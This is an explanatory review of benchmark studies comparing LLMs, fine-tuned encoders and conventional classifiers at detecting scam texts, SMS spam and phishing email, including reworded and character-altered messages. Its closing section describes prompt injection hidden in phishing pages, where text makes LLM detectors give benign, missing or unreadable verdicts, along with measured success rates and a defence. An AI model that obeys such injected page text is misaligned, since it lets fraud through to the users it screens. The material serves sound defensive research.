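| Detector | Micro-F1, researchers' messages | Micro-F1, company's messages | Average recall, researchers' messages | Average recall, company's messages |
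|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.59 | 0.393 | 0.59 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | 0.610 | 0.596 | 0.535 | 0.527 |
| Always "scam" | 0.33 (BERT's test set), 0.47 (all) | 0.518 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Measured this way, BERT started about five points ahead of Llama and finished ten points behind. The early lead is uncertain because a test on 300 messages has a margin of error of almost six points either way, and BERT's 0.59 was the best result from eight training settings. BERT's 17-point fall is too large to be chance, while Llama's score hardly changed.

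### What the LLMs did with clean messages

Many of the LLMs caught scams by treating nearly every message as suspicious. With the plain prompt, five of the nine recognised more than 90% of the scams. One of them, Llama 3 8B, recognised only 1.9% of the clean messages. Judging by its precision, it labelled about 2,640 of the 2,742 messages as scams. The best overall model with this prompt, o1, recognised 92.4% of scams and 58.3% of clean messages. It labelled the remaining clean messages "scam" or "uncertain", and only a "scam" label is strictly a false alarm.

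Topcuoglu and colleagues also tried a prompt that opened with a list of twelve common signs of a scam, such as urgency and unusual forms of payment.

| Model | Scams recognised, plain prompt | Clean recognised, plain prompt | Scams recognised, with list of signs | Clean recognised, with list of signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5% | 1.9% | 81.5% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 91.8% | 41.9% |
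| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.9% | 42.6% | 86.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.9% | 11.0% | 92.2% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 32.9% | 88.6% | 28.2% |
| o1 | 92.4% | 58.3% | 93.1% | 55.3% |

The list made most of the models more likely to label a message clean, perhaps because they looked for the specific things on it and didn't find them. GPT-4 Turbo improved on both scams and clean messages, but its recall on the uncertain class fell from 53.1% to 20.7%. GPT-4o and o1 got slightly worse at recognising clean messages.

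Other prompts made detection much worse. When asked to give the best argument on each side before its verdict, Mistral 7B labelled almost every message uncertain and recognised only 10.3% of scams. Adding safety ratings for any links in the message cut GPT-4 Turbo's recall on scams from 82.9% to 10.5%. Llama 3.1 70B achieved the highest micro-F1 in the study, 0.653, with ten labelled examples in the prompt.

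Nobody could have predicted these differences from the wording of the prompts, so an operator needs some labelled messages to choose a prompt. This weakens the claim that an LLM needs no labelled data. A few hundred labelled messages would probably be enough to detect differences this large.

### Why BERT fell so far

BERT had very few examples to learn from, while Bista and colleagues' BERT had more than twenty times as many. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a study of how many labels a trained model needs to overtake a zero-shot one, cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on few examples is unstable. BERT's results were consistent with those findings, as its micro-F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 depending on the training settings.

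Like Bista and colleagues' model, it may also have learned to recognise where messages came from, which is useless on a company's data. Reddit and Google images supplied 78% of the scams, while the paid workers supplied 58% of the clean messages.

Many of the messages came from people who already suspected a scam. Someone who posts a clean message to ask about it has usually noticed something odd, so these messages are harder to clear than ordinary ones, and the LLMs may have raised more false alarms than they would in a normal inbox. But this can't explain Llama 3 8B's false alarms, because it recognised only about 12 clean messages in total, while 376 of the clean messages came from workers who were asked for legitimate mail.

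The "uncertain" label lowers every model's score, because a model that classifies a message with this label as a scam gets no credit, even if the message was one. The label applies to 29% of the researchers' messages and 33% of the company's. About 63% of o1's errors were on these messages.

The result doesn't prove that LLMs recognise new frauds. The company's messages came from a different source, but nobody sorted them into kinds of scam that BERT had trained on and kinds it hadn't. A cleaner test would exclude one kind, such as parcel-delivery scams, from the training set and then test on it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of fine-tuning. Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,200 messages, and both did worse than BERT on the 300 test messages, scoring 0.543 and 0.553. They didn't report how those two models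 did on the company's data, where a fall similar to BERT's would have suggested that fine-tuning was the cause.

### What fresh labels might recover

Topcuoglu and colleagues suggest that retraining BERT on messages from the new source might close the gap. They didn't test this, but other studies show how much labeled messages from the target source can help.

In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on conversations in which a bank's agent asks a customer about a suspicious payment. The detector has to identify which of 18 kinds of scam is behind the payment. RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder trained on 948 of these conversations, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 66.2%. GPT-5.4, among the strongest commercial models at the time, scored 45.8% with five examples in the prompt. The team's own system, an encoder with further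 training on scam reports and reworded conversations, scored 71.4%.

That is a large lead for an encoder over a recent LLM, but the task suits a model trained on examples. The researchers defined the 18 categories themselves, and a model learns the boundaries between them better from hundreds of examples than from a description. The conversations were also synthetic, based on real calls, so the training and test sets share a style. The task also involved naming known types of scam, which is a different skill from noticing a new one.

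Training on labelled examples can also reduce false alarms. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Google's Gemini wrongly flagged 351 legitimate messages, while a small LLM fine-tuned for the task made 4 errors on 1,426 messages. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a small LLM mistook a genuine police request to appear with identification for a scam, but classified it correctly after fine-tuning on both fraudulent and legitimate dialogues.

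If this also holds for BERT, a few thousand recent messages from the company might have recovered much of the loss. Someone would still have to notice each new scam, then collect and label examples. The LLM's advantage is greatest during that delay.

### Link scams and wrong-number texts

Lu and Butler's collection runs to December 2025 and is far larger, with 175,430 message exchanges. They used a plain, one-sentence prompt, like one an ordinary user might type, to ask four LLMs whether each text looked like a scam. For legitimate text, they used Topical Chat, a public set of more than 230,000 texts from people chatting about general subjects.

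Llama 3.3 (2024) did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and flagging 0.5% of the legitimate texts. Llama 4 Scout (2025) missed more than twice as many scams, and GPT-5 (2025) missed 18.8%. Mistral Fraud, which its developer had fine-tuned on synthetic fraud transcripts, flagged 60.2% of the legitimate texts. It had apparently learned little in training about legitimate conversation.

The 0.5% false-positive rate is probably an underestimate, because Topical Chat doesn't contain the bank alerts and parcel notices that real scams imitate. Even at that rate, about a third of Llama 3.3's alarms would be false in an inbox where one text in a hundred is a scam.

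The miss rates may be too high, because Lu and Butler appear to have counted every exchange from the forums as a scam. Topcuoglu and colleagues used one of those forums, and of the 1,270 posts they kept from people asking whether something was a scam, they judged 118 clean and 436 uncertain. Some of the answers counted as misses for GPT-5 could therefore be correct.

Performance varied greatly by type of scam, and all four models did worst on wrong-number scams, which open with a text such as "Hi Anna, are we still on for Saturday?" The text has no link, no request and no mention of money, and some senders really have mistyped a number. The scam develops only if the recipient replies, and it takes a different course each time. The models had similar trouble with romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) points out that most of a romance-baiting scam is friendly conversation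 with no obvious ill intent. A better model could do only so much with the opening text, because it doesn't yet contain evidence of a scam.

Fake parcel and toll notices were among the easiest scams to detect. Lu and Butler found 2,646 copies of one script, in which the sender says a parcel is stuck because of an incomplete address and asks the recipient to confirm the address through a link. The copies differ in little except the courier's name. Once someone has labelled a few, a conventional classifier could catch most of the rest by their wording, and an LLM's general knowledge adds little. But scripts repeated this closely made up less than 5% of the collection.

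Scams that seek a reply are harder to detect, and they are also growing faster. Posts about them nearly doubled each year on average, while posts about link-based scams grew by 57% a year. Some of that growth may reflect more reporting rather than more scams.

GPT-5 also gave no verdict on 6,149 of the scam exchanges, or 3.5%, because Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which Lu and Butler used to run it, rejected them for "inappropriate content" such as profanity. Some of the swearing may have been the recipients' own, because two of the four forums are for people who bait scammers. Lu and Butler point out that if refused messages go through, a scammer can get past the filter by adding a swear word. If the operator blocks refused messages instead, it will also block messages between friends who swear at each other. A conventional classifier avoids this problem because it returns a score for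 any text.

### Scams that take a whole conversation

If a single text doesn't contain enough evidence, the detector can read the conversation as it develops. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes such a detector, built around DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025. After the first three messages, the model writes a summary that includes who the sender claims to be and how threatening the exchange looks. A second prompt then asks the model to decide, from the summary and the latest messages, whether a scam is under way. The system repeats this every five messages if it sees no threat and every two if the threat is high.

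The model was tested on 128 scam conversations, 110 of them real, and 150 harmless ones. The same model was also tested with different amounts of each conversation visible to it.

| What the model sees | Scams caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One message at a time | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| The last 6 messages | 60.9% | 0% |
| The last 16 messages | 82.0% | 0% |
| The whole conversation in one prompt | 96.9% | 1.3% |
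| A running summary (the full system) | 98.4% | 2.7% |

The single-message detector had caught all 287 phishing texts in a separate set of text messages, but it failed on conversations because most of the messages in them are harmless when read alone. The last two rows differ by only two scams and two false alarms, so the summary is useful mainly because it can warn the user early and keeps prompts short. In a second test, the system caught all 83 real romance frauds, which had a median length of 469 messages, and it caught half of them within the first six messages. That test included no harmless conversations, so it could not measure false alarms.

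All four false alarms in the main test were harmless wrong-number chats that had gone on for a while. Adnan and colleagues then wrote 76 harmless conversations that begin the way scams do, for example with a recruiter getting in touch or a relative asking for help. The system flagged five of them (6.6%), including two of the ten that began with a wrong number. If one in a hundred conversations with strangers were a scam, about 27% of warnings would be correct at a false-positive rate of 2.7%, and 13% at a rate of 6.6%. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the system only shows a discreet warning on the user's own phone, but hardly if it blocks the sender.

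This is good evidence that a recent LLM can follow a slow scam with no training examples. It doesn't show that an LLM is necessary, because Adnan and colleagues didn't compare it with a trained classifier. Small trained models can follow conversations too. In *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on top of a ready-made speech encoder to score phone calls from the sound alone. It gives its first score after ten seconds and updates it every two seconds. Its ROC AUC was 0.995 on 320 synthetic calls, half of them fraudulent. But its training calls came from the same set of synthetic dialogues, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar scams.

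Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PreScam*, compared language models with conventional classifiers on 11,573 scam conversations that an LLM had reconstructed from victims' reports. After each turn, the detector had to estimate whether the scammer was about to make the final move, such as asking for payment. A fine-tuned BERT had an AUC of 0.834, and logistic regression on TF-IDF word scores had an AUC of 0.811. Four zero-shot LLMs, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast (both 2025), scored between 0.633 and 0.699.

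A model given only the number of turns so far scored 0.776, better than all four LLMs. The trained models could learn how long reported scams usually last, but the LLMs had no access to that information. Every conversation in the set was a scam, so BERT's lead is in predicting when the demand will come. The LLMs might do better at telling a scammer from a genuine new friend, which is a separate problem.

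## SMS spam and phishing email that attackers reword

A filter has to catch new kinds of scam as well as old ones that fraudsters have reworded or changed only in their characters. Comparing detectors on this problem therefore means measuring each one's performance on the original messages and how much that performance drops when the messages change.

### Spam texts before anyone altered them

*SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) tested six LLMs from 2023 and 2024 on 10,000 text messages, half of them spam, drawn at random from a collection of 67,018 texts from 2012 to 2023. In this collection, "spam" includes advertising as well as fraud. All six models are now several generations old, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

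Each cell below gives the share of legitimate texts flagged, then the share of spam missed.

| Model | No examples | Ten random spam examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.20% / 14.3% | 0.10% / 25.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.80% / 15.4% | 0.50% / 32.8% | – |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 16.8% / 8.1% | 45.1% / 4.7% | 0.96% / 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.6% / 2.6% | 93.9% / 0% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.6% / 1.6% | 31.8% / 8.7% | 0.04% / 9.5% |
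| Llama 2 13B | 47.6% / 47.6% | 98.0% / 0% | 1.5% / 12.0% |

Without examples, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only about 10 of the 5,000 legitimate texts but missed more than 700 spam messages. Llama 2 70B caught nearly all the spam but also flagged over half of the legitimate texts. If one text in a hundred were spam, about 81% of GPT-4's alarms would be correct, compared with 2% of Llama's.

Random examples in the prompt made GPT-4 and DeepSeek less likely to label a message as spam, but made the two smallest models flag almost everything. Salman and Basta then chose examples for each model that resembled the messages it had misclassified, and kept swapping them until accuracy on 400 messages stopped rising. With ten such examples, GPT-4 missed 7.1% of the spam. When the prompt also told it to reason in steps, it missed 3.9% and flagged 0.9% of legitimate texts.

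Those are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the examples using the same messages on which they scored the model. The size of the test is also unclear, because they describe 200 legitimate messages but report a false-positive rate of 0.20% for GPT-4 with ten examples, which would be less than one message.

Fine-tuning on the remaining 57,000 messages helped more. Both of Mixtral's error rates fell below 2%, although it still flagged nearly five times as many legitimate texts as GPT-4 did with no training.

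The same group at Macquarie University later tested other kinds of detector in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which allows a comparison with these results. They used what appears to be the same collection and built their test set in the same way, though the random draws may differ. Their support vector machine (SVM), a conventional classifier that worked from word counts, flagged 0.28% of legitimate texts and missed 9.5% of spam. Their fine-tuned BERT flagged 0.30% and missed 1.1%. Both of BERT's error rates were lower than those of the fine-tuned Mixtral, although Mixtral is hundreds of times larger.

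### Trained on old spam, tested on new

All of those tests shuffled old and new messages together. Salman and Basta also tested for concept drift. They trained five conventional and older neural models and fine-tuned Mixtral on the UCI SMS Spam Collection, released in 2012, then tested all of them on spam that people reported between 2020 and 2023.

| Detector | Spam caught, old texts | Spam caught, 2020–2023 | Legitimate flagged, old texts | Legitimate flagged, new test |
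|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 98.0% | 7.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 15.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 94.6% | 26.6% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| LSTM (neural network) | 94.6% | 29.2% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| CNN (neural network) | 94.6% | 29.2% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned on old texts | not reported | 81.1% | not reported | 0.3% |
| The same, with five recent spam examples in the prompt | not reported | 92.8% | not reported | 0.5% |

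The SVM's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 53.5%, barely better than guessing on a balanced test. It let through 93% of the spam but still rarely flagged legitimate messages, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked messages would not have noticed the failure.

The "before" figures for the conventional models are probably too good. Salman and Basta say they held out a fifth of the old collection for testing. The UCI collection has 747 spam texts, so a fifth would contain about 150, and missing one would give a miss rate of 0.67%. The random forest's reported miss rate is 0.13%, or about one in 750. The test therefore seems to have covered the whole collection, perhaps including the messages used for training. The LSTM and CNN rows are also identical, which suggests a copying error. Neither problem explains the low detection rates on new spam for the SVM and the random forest.

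Mixtral has no "before" score, so the drop in its performance can't be measured. It was released in December 2023, so its general training text probably included material from the years when the test messages were circulating, while the SVM was trained only on the old texts. Broad training can therefore make up for an outdated set of examples, but Mixtral might do worse on spam written after its release.

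The comparison between old and new spam also mixes the effects of time and source, because the two sets came from different collections. Salman and Basta gave Mixtral five recent examples, which helped it a lot, but they didn't retrain the conventional models on any recent messages, although an operator normally would.

An encoder's general training doesn't seem to give it the same protection. In an earlier study by Li and colleagues, which Salman and Basta cite, a BERT model trained on the UCI collection fell from 99.0% accuracy to 60.3% on recent spam. Salman and colleagues trained BERT on the larger collection, which has newer messages, and it caught 910 of 913 scam texts from Smishtank, a separate set published in 2024. Most of those texts resembled something in its training data, and the test couldn't measure false alarms because the set has no legitimate messages. Still, the result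 suggests that much of the earlier drop in accuracy came from old training examples and that newer ones could repair it.

Real traffic may be harder than any of these collections. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) uses 43,741 outgoing texts from a working system, with the carriers' delivery decisions as labels. DeBERTa, an encoder, had an F1 of 0.84. Another encoder, which also used the timing of messages, caught 91.3% of the spam in a balanced set of 20,000, but its F1 of 0.838 implies that it flagged about 27% of the legitimate texts. Some of those texts may have been spam that the carriers delivered by mistake. The paper does not compare its models on a single time-ordered split, which it leaves for future work.

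### Altered characters and words

A spammer can alter a message in seconds, much faster than drift, which happens over years. Researchers in both Macquarie studies set aside 300 spam texts and altered them in nine ways. Six of the alterations are visible edits to characters or words, made only to common spam keywords, and three change the text's encoding in ways a reader can't see. Salman and Basta ran only LLMs on the altered texts and quoted other studies for the conventional models. Salman and colleagues later ran conventional models and encoders on the same types of alteration.

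The table shows the share of spam caught. It omits one encoding change that was not preserved when Salman and colleagues sent test messages between real phones.

| Detector | Unaltered | Six visible edits (range) | Invisible characters | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 98.7% | 98.7–99.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2, zero-shot | 89.3% | 91.5–94.9% | 81.6% | 90.5% |
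| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.9–100% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 94.1–97.2% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 70.7–76.3% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| SVM | 76.8% | 10.5–18.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Random forest | 61.7% | 12.0–13.5% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| LightGBM | 62.8% | 8.9–9.9% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The models that count words lost by far the most accuracy. An SVM treats a keyword with one changed character as an unknown word, which adds nothing to the spam score. FastText, a small classifier that can also use parts of words, kept more of its accuracy after visible edits. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into fragments and also uses the surrounding words, which is probably why it caught at least 94% of the visibly edited spam. Look-alike characters from other alphabets leave BERT with few familiar fragments.

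The LLMs' performance fell very little, except for DeepSeek's, which dropped almost eight points when messages contained invisible characters. Several LLMs caught more spam after the alterations than before, possibly because odd spelling itself helps a model trained on a lot of ordinary text identify spam.

This gap between the families is large, but the test probably exaggerates it. The altered set contains only spam, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2 70B caught at least 94.9% of the spam after every alteration, but it also flagged half of the legitimate texts, so its high score means little. GPT-4's result is more convincing because GPT-4 rarely flagged legitimate texts.

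The 300 texts also don't look like a random sample. GPT-4 caught 98.7% of them unaltered but only 85.7% of the spam in the full test, a difference far too large to be chance. The SVM caught 76.8% of the small set and 90.5% of the full one. But none of this could plausibly explain the SVM's fall from 77% to 13%.

Encoders varied widely in how well they withstood the same edit, even when they shared an architecture. Salman and colleagues downloaded 33 spam detectors from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and got 11 to run. They tested the seven best, most of them based on BERT or its relatives, on altered spam. One detector's score fell from 99.7% to 17.6% both with invisible characters and with look-alike characters. Another caught more spam after each visible edit than before.

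Commercial filters did no better. The researchers sent real texts to phones running three spam-filtering apps, using a new SIM card so that the apps could not rely on the sender's history. The best app, Mezo, caught 89.6% of the unaltered spam, but only 47.3% to 72.5% after visible edits and about 42% after either encoding change.

### What retraining and voting restore

Adversarial training adds altered messages, with the correct labels, to the training data. Salman and colleagues trained BERT this way, using altered copies of a tenth of the spam, and its detection of texts with look-alike characters rose from 41.3% to 99.5%. After this training, BERT also caught at least 98.7% of the visibly edited spam.

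BERT's false-positive rate rose too, from 0.30% to 0.82%. If one text in a hundred is spam, its precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually spam, falls from 77% to 55%. The paper reports precision only down to 5% spam, where it is still 86%. The paper also gives the source of the added spam as the training set in one place and the test set in another, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

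Attackers may use an alteration that the defender hasn't trained on, so the researchers retrained BERT with only one visible edit and invisible characters. It scored within 2.3 points of the fully trained version on the other five visible edits, but on look-alike characters it reached 79.7%, nearly 20 points lower. Training on one alteration therefore protects better against similar alterations than against those that work differently.

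Another defence is to run several detectors and treat a message as suspect if any one of them flags it. This works only if another detector tends to catch the messages that one misses. Salman and colleagues cite earlier work which found that alterations that fool one model fool others to varying degrees, depending most on how each model splits text into tokens. Salman and colleagues didn't measure this directly, but their results for groups of detectors give some indication of it.

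The three best models were fastText, BERT and the LSTM, which missed 66.6%, 58.7% and 27.6% of the texts with look-alike characters, respectively. Of these texts, 16.6% got past all three models. If the models' misses were unrelated, about 11% would have, so the models share some weaknesses. Adding four more models reduced the share that got past every model only to 15.0%, and raised the share of legitimate texts flagged by at least one model from 2.9% to 11.4%.

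The best group was fastText, the LSTM and the partly retrained BERT. It caught 88.6% of the spam with look-alike characters, an alteration none of the three had trained on, but it also flagged 2.9% of legitimate texts. If 1% of texts were spam, only about a quarter of the texts it flagged would be spam. Requiring at least two of the three models to agree would reduce false alarms but lower detection of the look-alike texts to 48.6%.

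Retraining one encoder is a better choice than a group of models for a known alteration, because it caught more spam with fewer false alarms. A group is more useful against unanticipated alterations. An operator could also convert look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before classifying a message. This might help even the word-counting classifiers, but neither study tested it.

### Email models on unaltered mail

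Emails usually contain more text than SMS messages, so attackers have more to reword and detectors have more to judge. Thapa and colleagues found that conventional models were much more accurate than small LLMs on unaltered emails. Their random forest was 98.0% accurate, and their best neural network, which reads an email's words in both directions, was 98.8% accurate. Five LLMs with 7 to 32 billion parameters were between 49% and 81% accurate, excluding unreadable answers. These LLMs were quantized, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save memory.

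The test favoured the trained models. Its 83,446 emails came from a 2007 spam collection and the archive of the energy company Enron. They were labelled for spam rather than phishing, but the LLMs were prompted to decide whether each email was a phishing or scam attempt. An LLM would be marked wrong for correctly deciding that an unwanted advertisement was not a scam, while a random forest could learn from the training examples to classify such advertisements as spam.

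Tarapiah, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models (LLMs) Versus Machine Learning (ML)*, also found conventional models slightly ahead. They used 26,365 emails, 29% of them phishing, then repeated the test after discarding legitimate emails until the classes were equal. The "LLMs" in the title are fine-tuned encoders with only 4 million to 66 million parameters.

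The false-positive rates below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Detector | Accuracy, 29% phishing | Accuracy, 50% phishing | Legitimate flagged, 29% phishing | Legitimate flagged, 50% phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| SVM | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Logistic regression | 97.5% | 98.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| DistilBERT | 98.4% | 98.4% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
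| BERT-Tiny | 92.0% | 92.0% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

Balancing the data made logistic regression more accurate but tripled its false-positive rate. Accuracy rose because the model caught more phishing, which made up a larger share of the new test set. In an ordinary inbox, the version trained on balanced data would raise many more false alarms. The encoders' false-positive rates also rose, while their accuracy barely changed.

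The researchers removed common words such as "the" and "not" from the emails, which may have hurt the encoders because they were pretrained on complete sentences. Models that count words lose little from this. The paper also reports that the encoders made 52% fewer errors than the conventional models, but that figure seems to be based on all 26,365 emails, including those used for training, so the results in the table are more reliable.

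### Phishing email rewritten by a language model

Tarapiah and colleagues included some LLM-written emails but didn't compare the same email before and after rewriting. Thapa and colleagues report figures for rewritten email from an earlier study. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Afane, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails to look more legitimate, once from instructions alone and once with three worked examples. They tested commercial filters, conventional classifiers and LLMs on the same 800 emails, half of them phishing.

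| Detector | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Accuracy, rewritten with examples | Points lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail filter | 97.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 5.9 |
| SpamAssassin | 96.8% | 91.9% | 89.8% | 7.0 |
| Proofpoint | 95.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 2.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 95.4% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 6.5 |
| SVM | 96.1% | 90.3% | 87.1% | 9.0 |
| Logistic regression | 96.8% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 8.3 |
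| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 95.8% | 94.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.4% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 5.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98.0% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 | 98.5% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 96.0% | 88.3% | 86.6% | 9.4 |

The conventional classifiers lost 7.9 points on average and the LLMs 5.3, a much smaller difference than with altered characters. This difference is also smaller than the differences within each group. Gemini lost more than any conventional classifier, while Proofpoint, a commercial filter, lost less than any LLM.

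Accuracy understates the harm to detection because GPT-4o rewrote only the phishing emails, which made up half the set. Each point of lost accuracy is therefore two points of lost recall. After the rewriting, the SVM missed 82 of 400 phishing emails, up from 10, and GPT-4o missed 35, up from 1.

These rewrites removed some of the content that makes an email look suspicious, whereas character edits leave the scam's content intact. Even an LLM that understands the text well therefore has less evidence to work with. The gentler emails may also persuade fewer people to click, but Afane and colleagues didn't measure this.

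Retraining helped the conventional classifiers here too. When Afane and colleagues added rewritten emails to the training data, the SVM's accuracy on rewritten phishing rose by 12.9 points to 94.4%, and logistic regression and naive Bayes each gained more than ten points. Part of that gain may come from the classifiers learning to recognise an LLM's style. If so, they could flag legitimate emails that people drafted with an LLM's help.

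A year later, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with newer models in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. They took phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all classified correctly, then used GPT-4o to rewrite them in a professional tone. Of the 189 usable rewrites, GPT-4o missed 8 (4.2%), Claude missed 24 (12.7%) and Grok missed none.

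Despite its perfect score, Grok had a precision of only 34% with a detailed prompt in a separate test on 200 emails, 10% of them phishing. That implies it flagged about a fifth of the legitimate emails, so the perfect score doesn't make it the best filter. Rewriting is less likely to help an attacker against a model that flags so much legitimate mail. The study has no conventional classifier for comparison. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) notes that few controlled studies have tested a word-based classifier and an encoder on the same manipulated emails.

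### Attackers who adapt to each detector

In all four studies of altered messages, the researchers changed each message in a set way and tested every detector on the result, whereas a real attacker can tailor the changes to the one detector in use.

Both SMS studies describe an attacker who can submit messages to the detector and see its verdicts, but the researchers most likely reused one set of altered messages for all the detectors. An attacker who saw each detector's verdicts would leave alone any message that already got through, so detection could only stay the same or fall. But GPT-4, Mixtral and one of the public encoders all caught more spam after some alterations. In email, too, GPT-4o rewrote the messages without feedback from the detectors under test.

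The attack Sethi and Kantardzic simulated does adapt to its target, but they didn't test it on LLMs, so there is no direct evidence here on whether LLMs would keep their advantage against an adaptive attacker.

A low miss rate on fixed alterations overstates the protection against an attacker who can keep rewording an email. Suppose each rewrite has a 4.2% chance of getting past the detector, as with GPT-4o in the test by Hasan and colleagues. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 versions would have a 58% chance of getting at least one through. Versions of the same email are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but it would still be higher than 4.2%.

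The attacker also needs a way to test rewrites. If a filter relies on a commercial LLM, anyone can pay to use the same model and test them in private, although the filter's exact prompt may be secret. A company's own classifier isn't publicly available, so the attacker has to send test messages through the live filter, where the company may notice them.

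## Instructions hidden in phishing pages

Phishers can reword an email to make it look less like fraud. If an LLM checks the message, they can instead leave the fraud unchanged and add text aimed at the model. Web pages suit this attack because they can contain a lot of text that the detector reads but visitors never notice.

Hiding instructions in a phishing page is a form of prompt injection. It works because the model receives the page's content in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many LLM applications cannot reliably separate the two.

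A random forest receives only measurements, such as the length of the address and the number of forms on the page, and its training fixes how it uses them. A phisher can also mislead a random forest by changing those measurements, but no sentence on the page can give it a new task or stop it from returning a score. A fine-tuned encoder processes the page's text, so the phisher's wording can shift its score, but it can still return only a score.

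### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested prompt injection against LLM phishing detectors and sorted the attacks by their effect. The most obvious effect is that the model calls a phishing page legitimate. The injected text can cause this by giving the page an innocent explanation or by getting the model to judge by weaker standards.

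Other attacks leave the operator without a usable verdict. The model may refuse to answer because the injected text triggers its safety rules or the cloud provider's content filter, as profanity did in ordinary scam texts. It may also answer in a form the operator's script can't read. In one case, GPT-5 listed clear signs of phishing in its explanation but put a word other than "true" or "false" in the verdict field. Or the injected text may give the model a long, pointless task, which slows detection, raises its cost and can use up the model's output limit before it reaches a verdict.

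As with refused scam texts, when a model gives no verdict on a page, the operator has to either allow the page or block it. Blocking these pages could shut out many legitimate ones. When Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages, 20.3% of the runs on full HTML ended in an error, compared with 0.7% on plain text, because the HTML was too long for some of the models.

### 2,000 constructed pages

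Koide and colleagues built imitation login pages for ten heavily impersonated brands, including Microsoft, Amazon and Spotify. They put each of 25 injected messages in eight positions on each brand's page, one at a time, which made 2,000 pages. Thirteen of the messages were meant to change the verdict, four to cause a refusal, five to spoil the format of the answer and three to exhaust the model's processing.

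Each model received a page's HTML, screenshot and address under one of three set-ups. The first was a simple prompt asking whether the page was phishing. The second was a detailed prompt from the team's earlier work, with directions for inspecting the domain, HTML and screenshot. The third added the team's defence, InjectDefuser.

The attack success rate is the share of pages for which the system returned anything other than a phishing verdict, including refusals and unreadable answers. Before adding any injections, the researchers ran the ten original pages five times with every combination of model and set-up, and all the answers were correct. The pages also had random, meaningless domain names, which should have made them easy to recognise. The failures therefore come from the injected text.

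| Model | Constructed pages, simple prompt | Detailed prompt | With defence | Real pages, simple prompt | Detailed prompt | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% |

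All four models date from 2025. GPT-5 was the most resistant with the simple prompt, but it still failed on two pages in five. The detailed prompt helped GPT-5 a lot but made Grok worse on the constructed pages, so careful instructions about phishing do not reliably protect against injection.

Innocent explanations were the most effective kind of message. With the simple prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of pages with GPT-5 and 97.3% with Grok. Such a message needs no instructions, because the model treats its false claim about the page as evidence. This is hard to prevent without also making the LLM worse at using context to clear harmless pages that look odd.

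A general model also accepts more kinds of input than most conventional classifiers, and each kind gives the phisher another place to put text. Models that were better at reading screenshots were also better at picking up the instructions in them, so improving a detector's ability to read screenshots can make it easier to attack.

Giving the LLM a narrower task didn't remove the problem. Some detectors use a model only to decide whether a page asks for login details, or to name the brand it imitates. On 40 altered screenshots, GPT-5 failed at the first task 8 times and the second 5 times, while Llama failed at the first 10 times and the second once. The samples are small, but they show that attacks can also work on yes-or-no questions.

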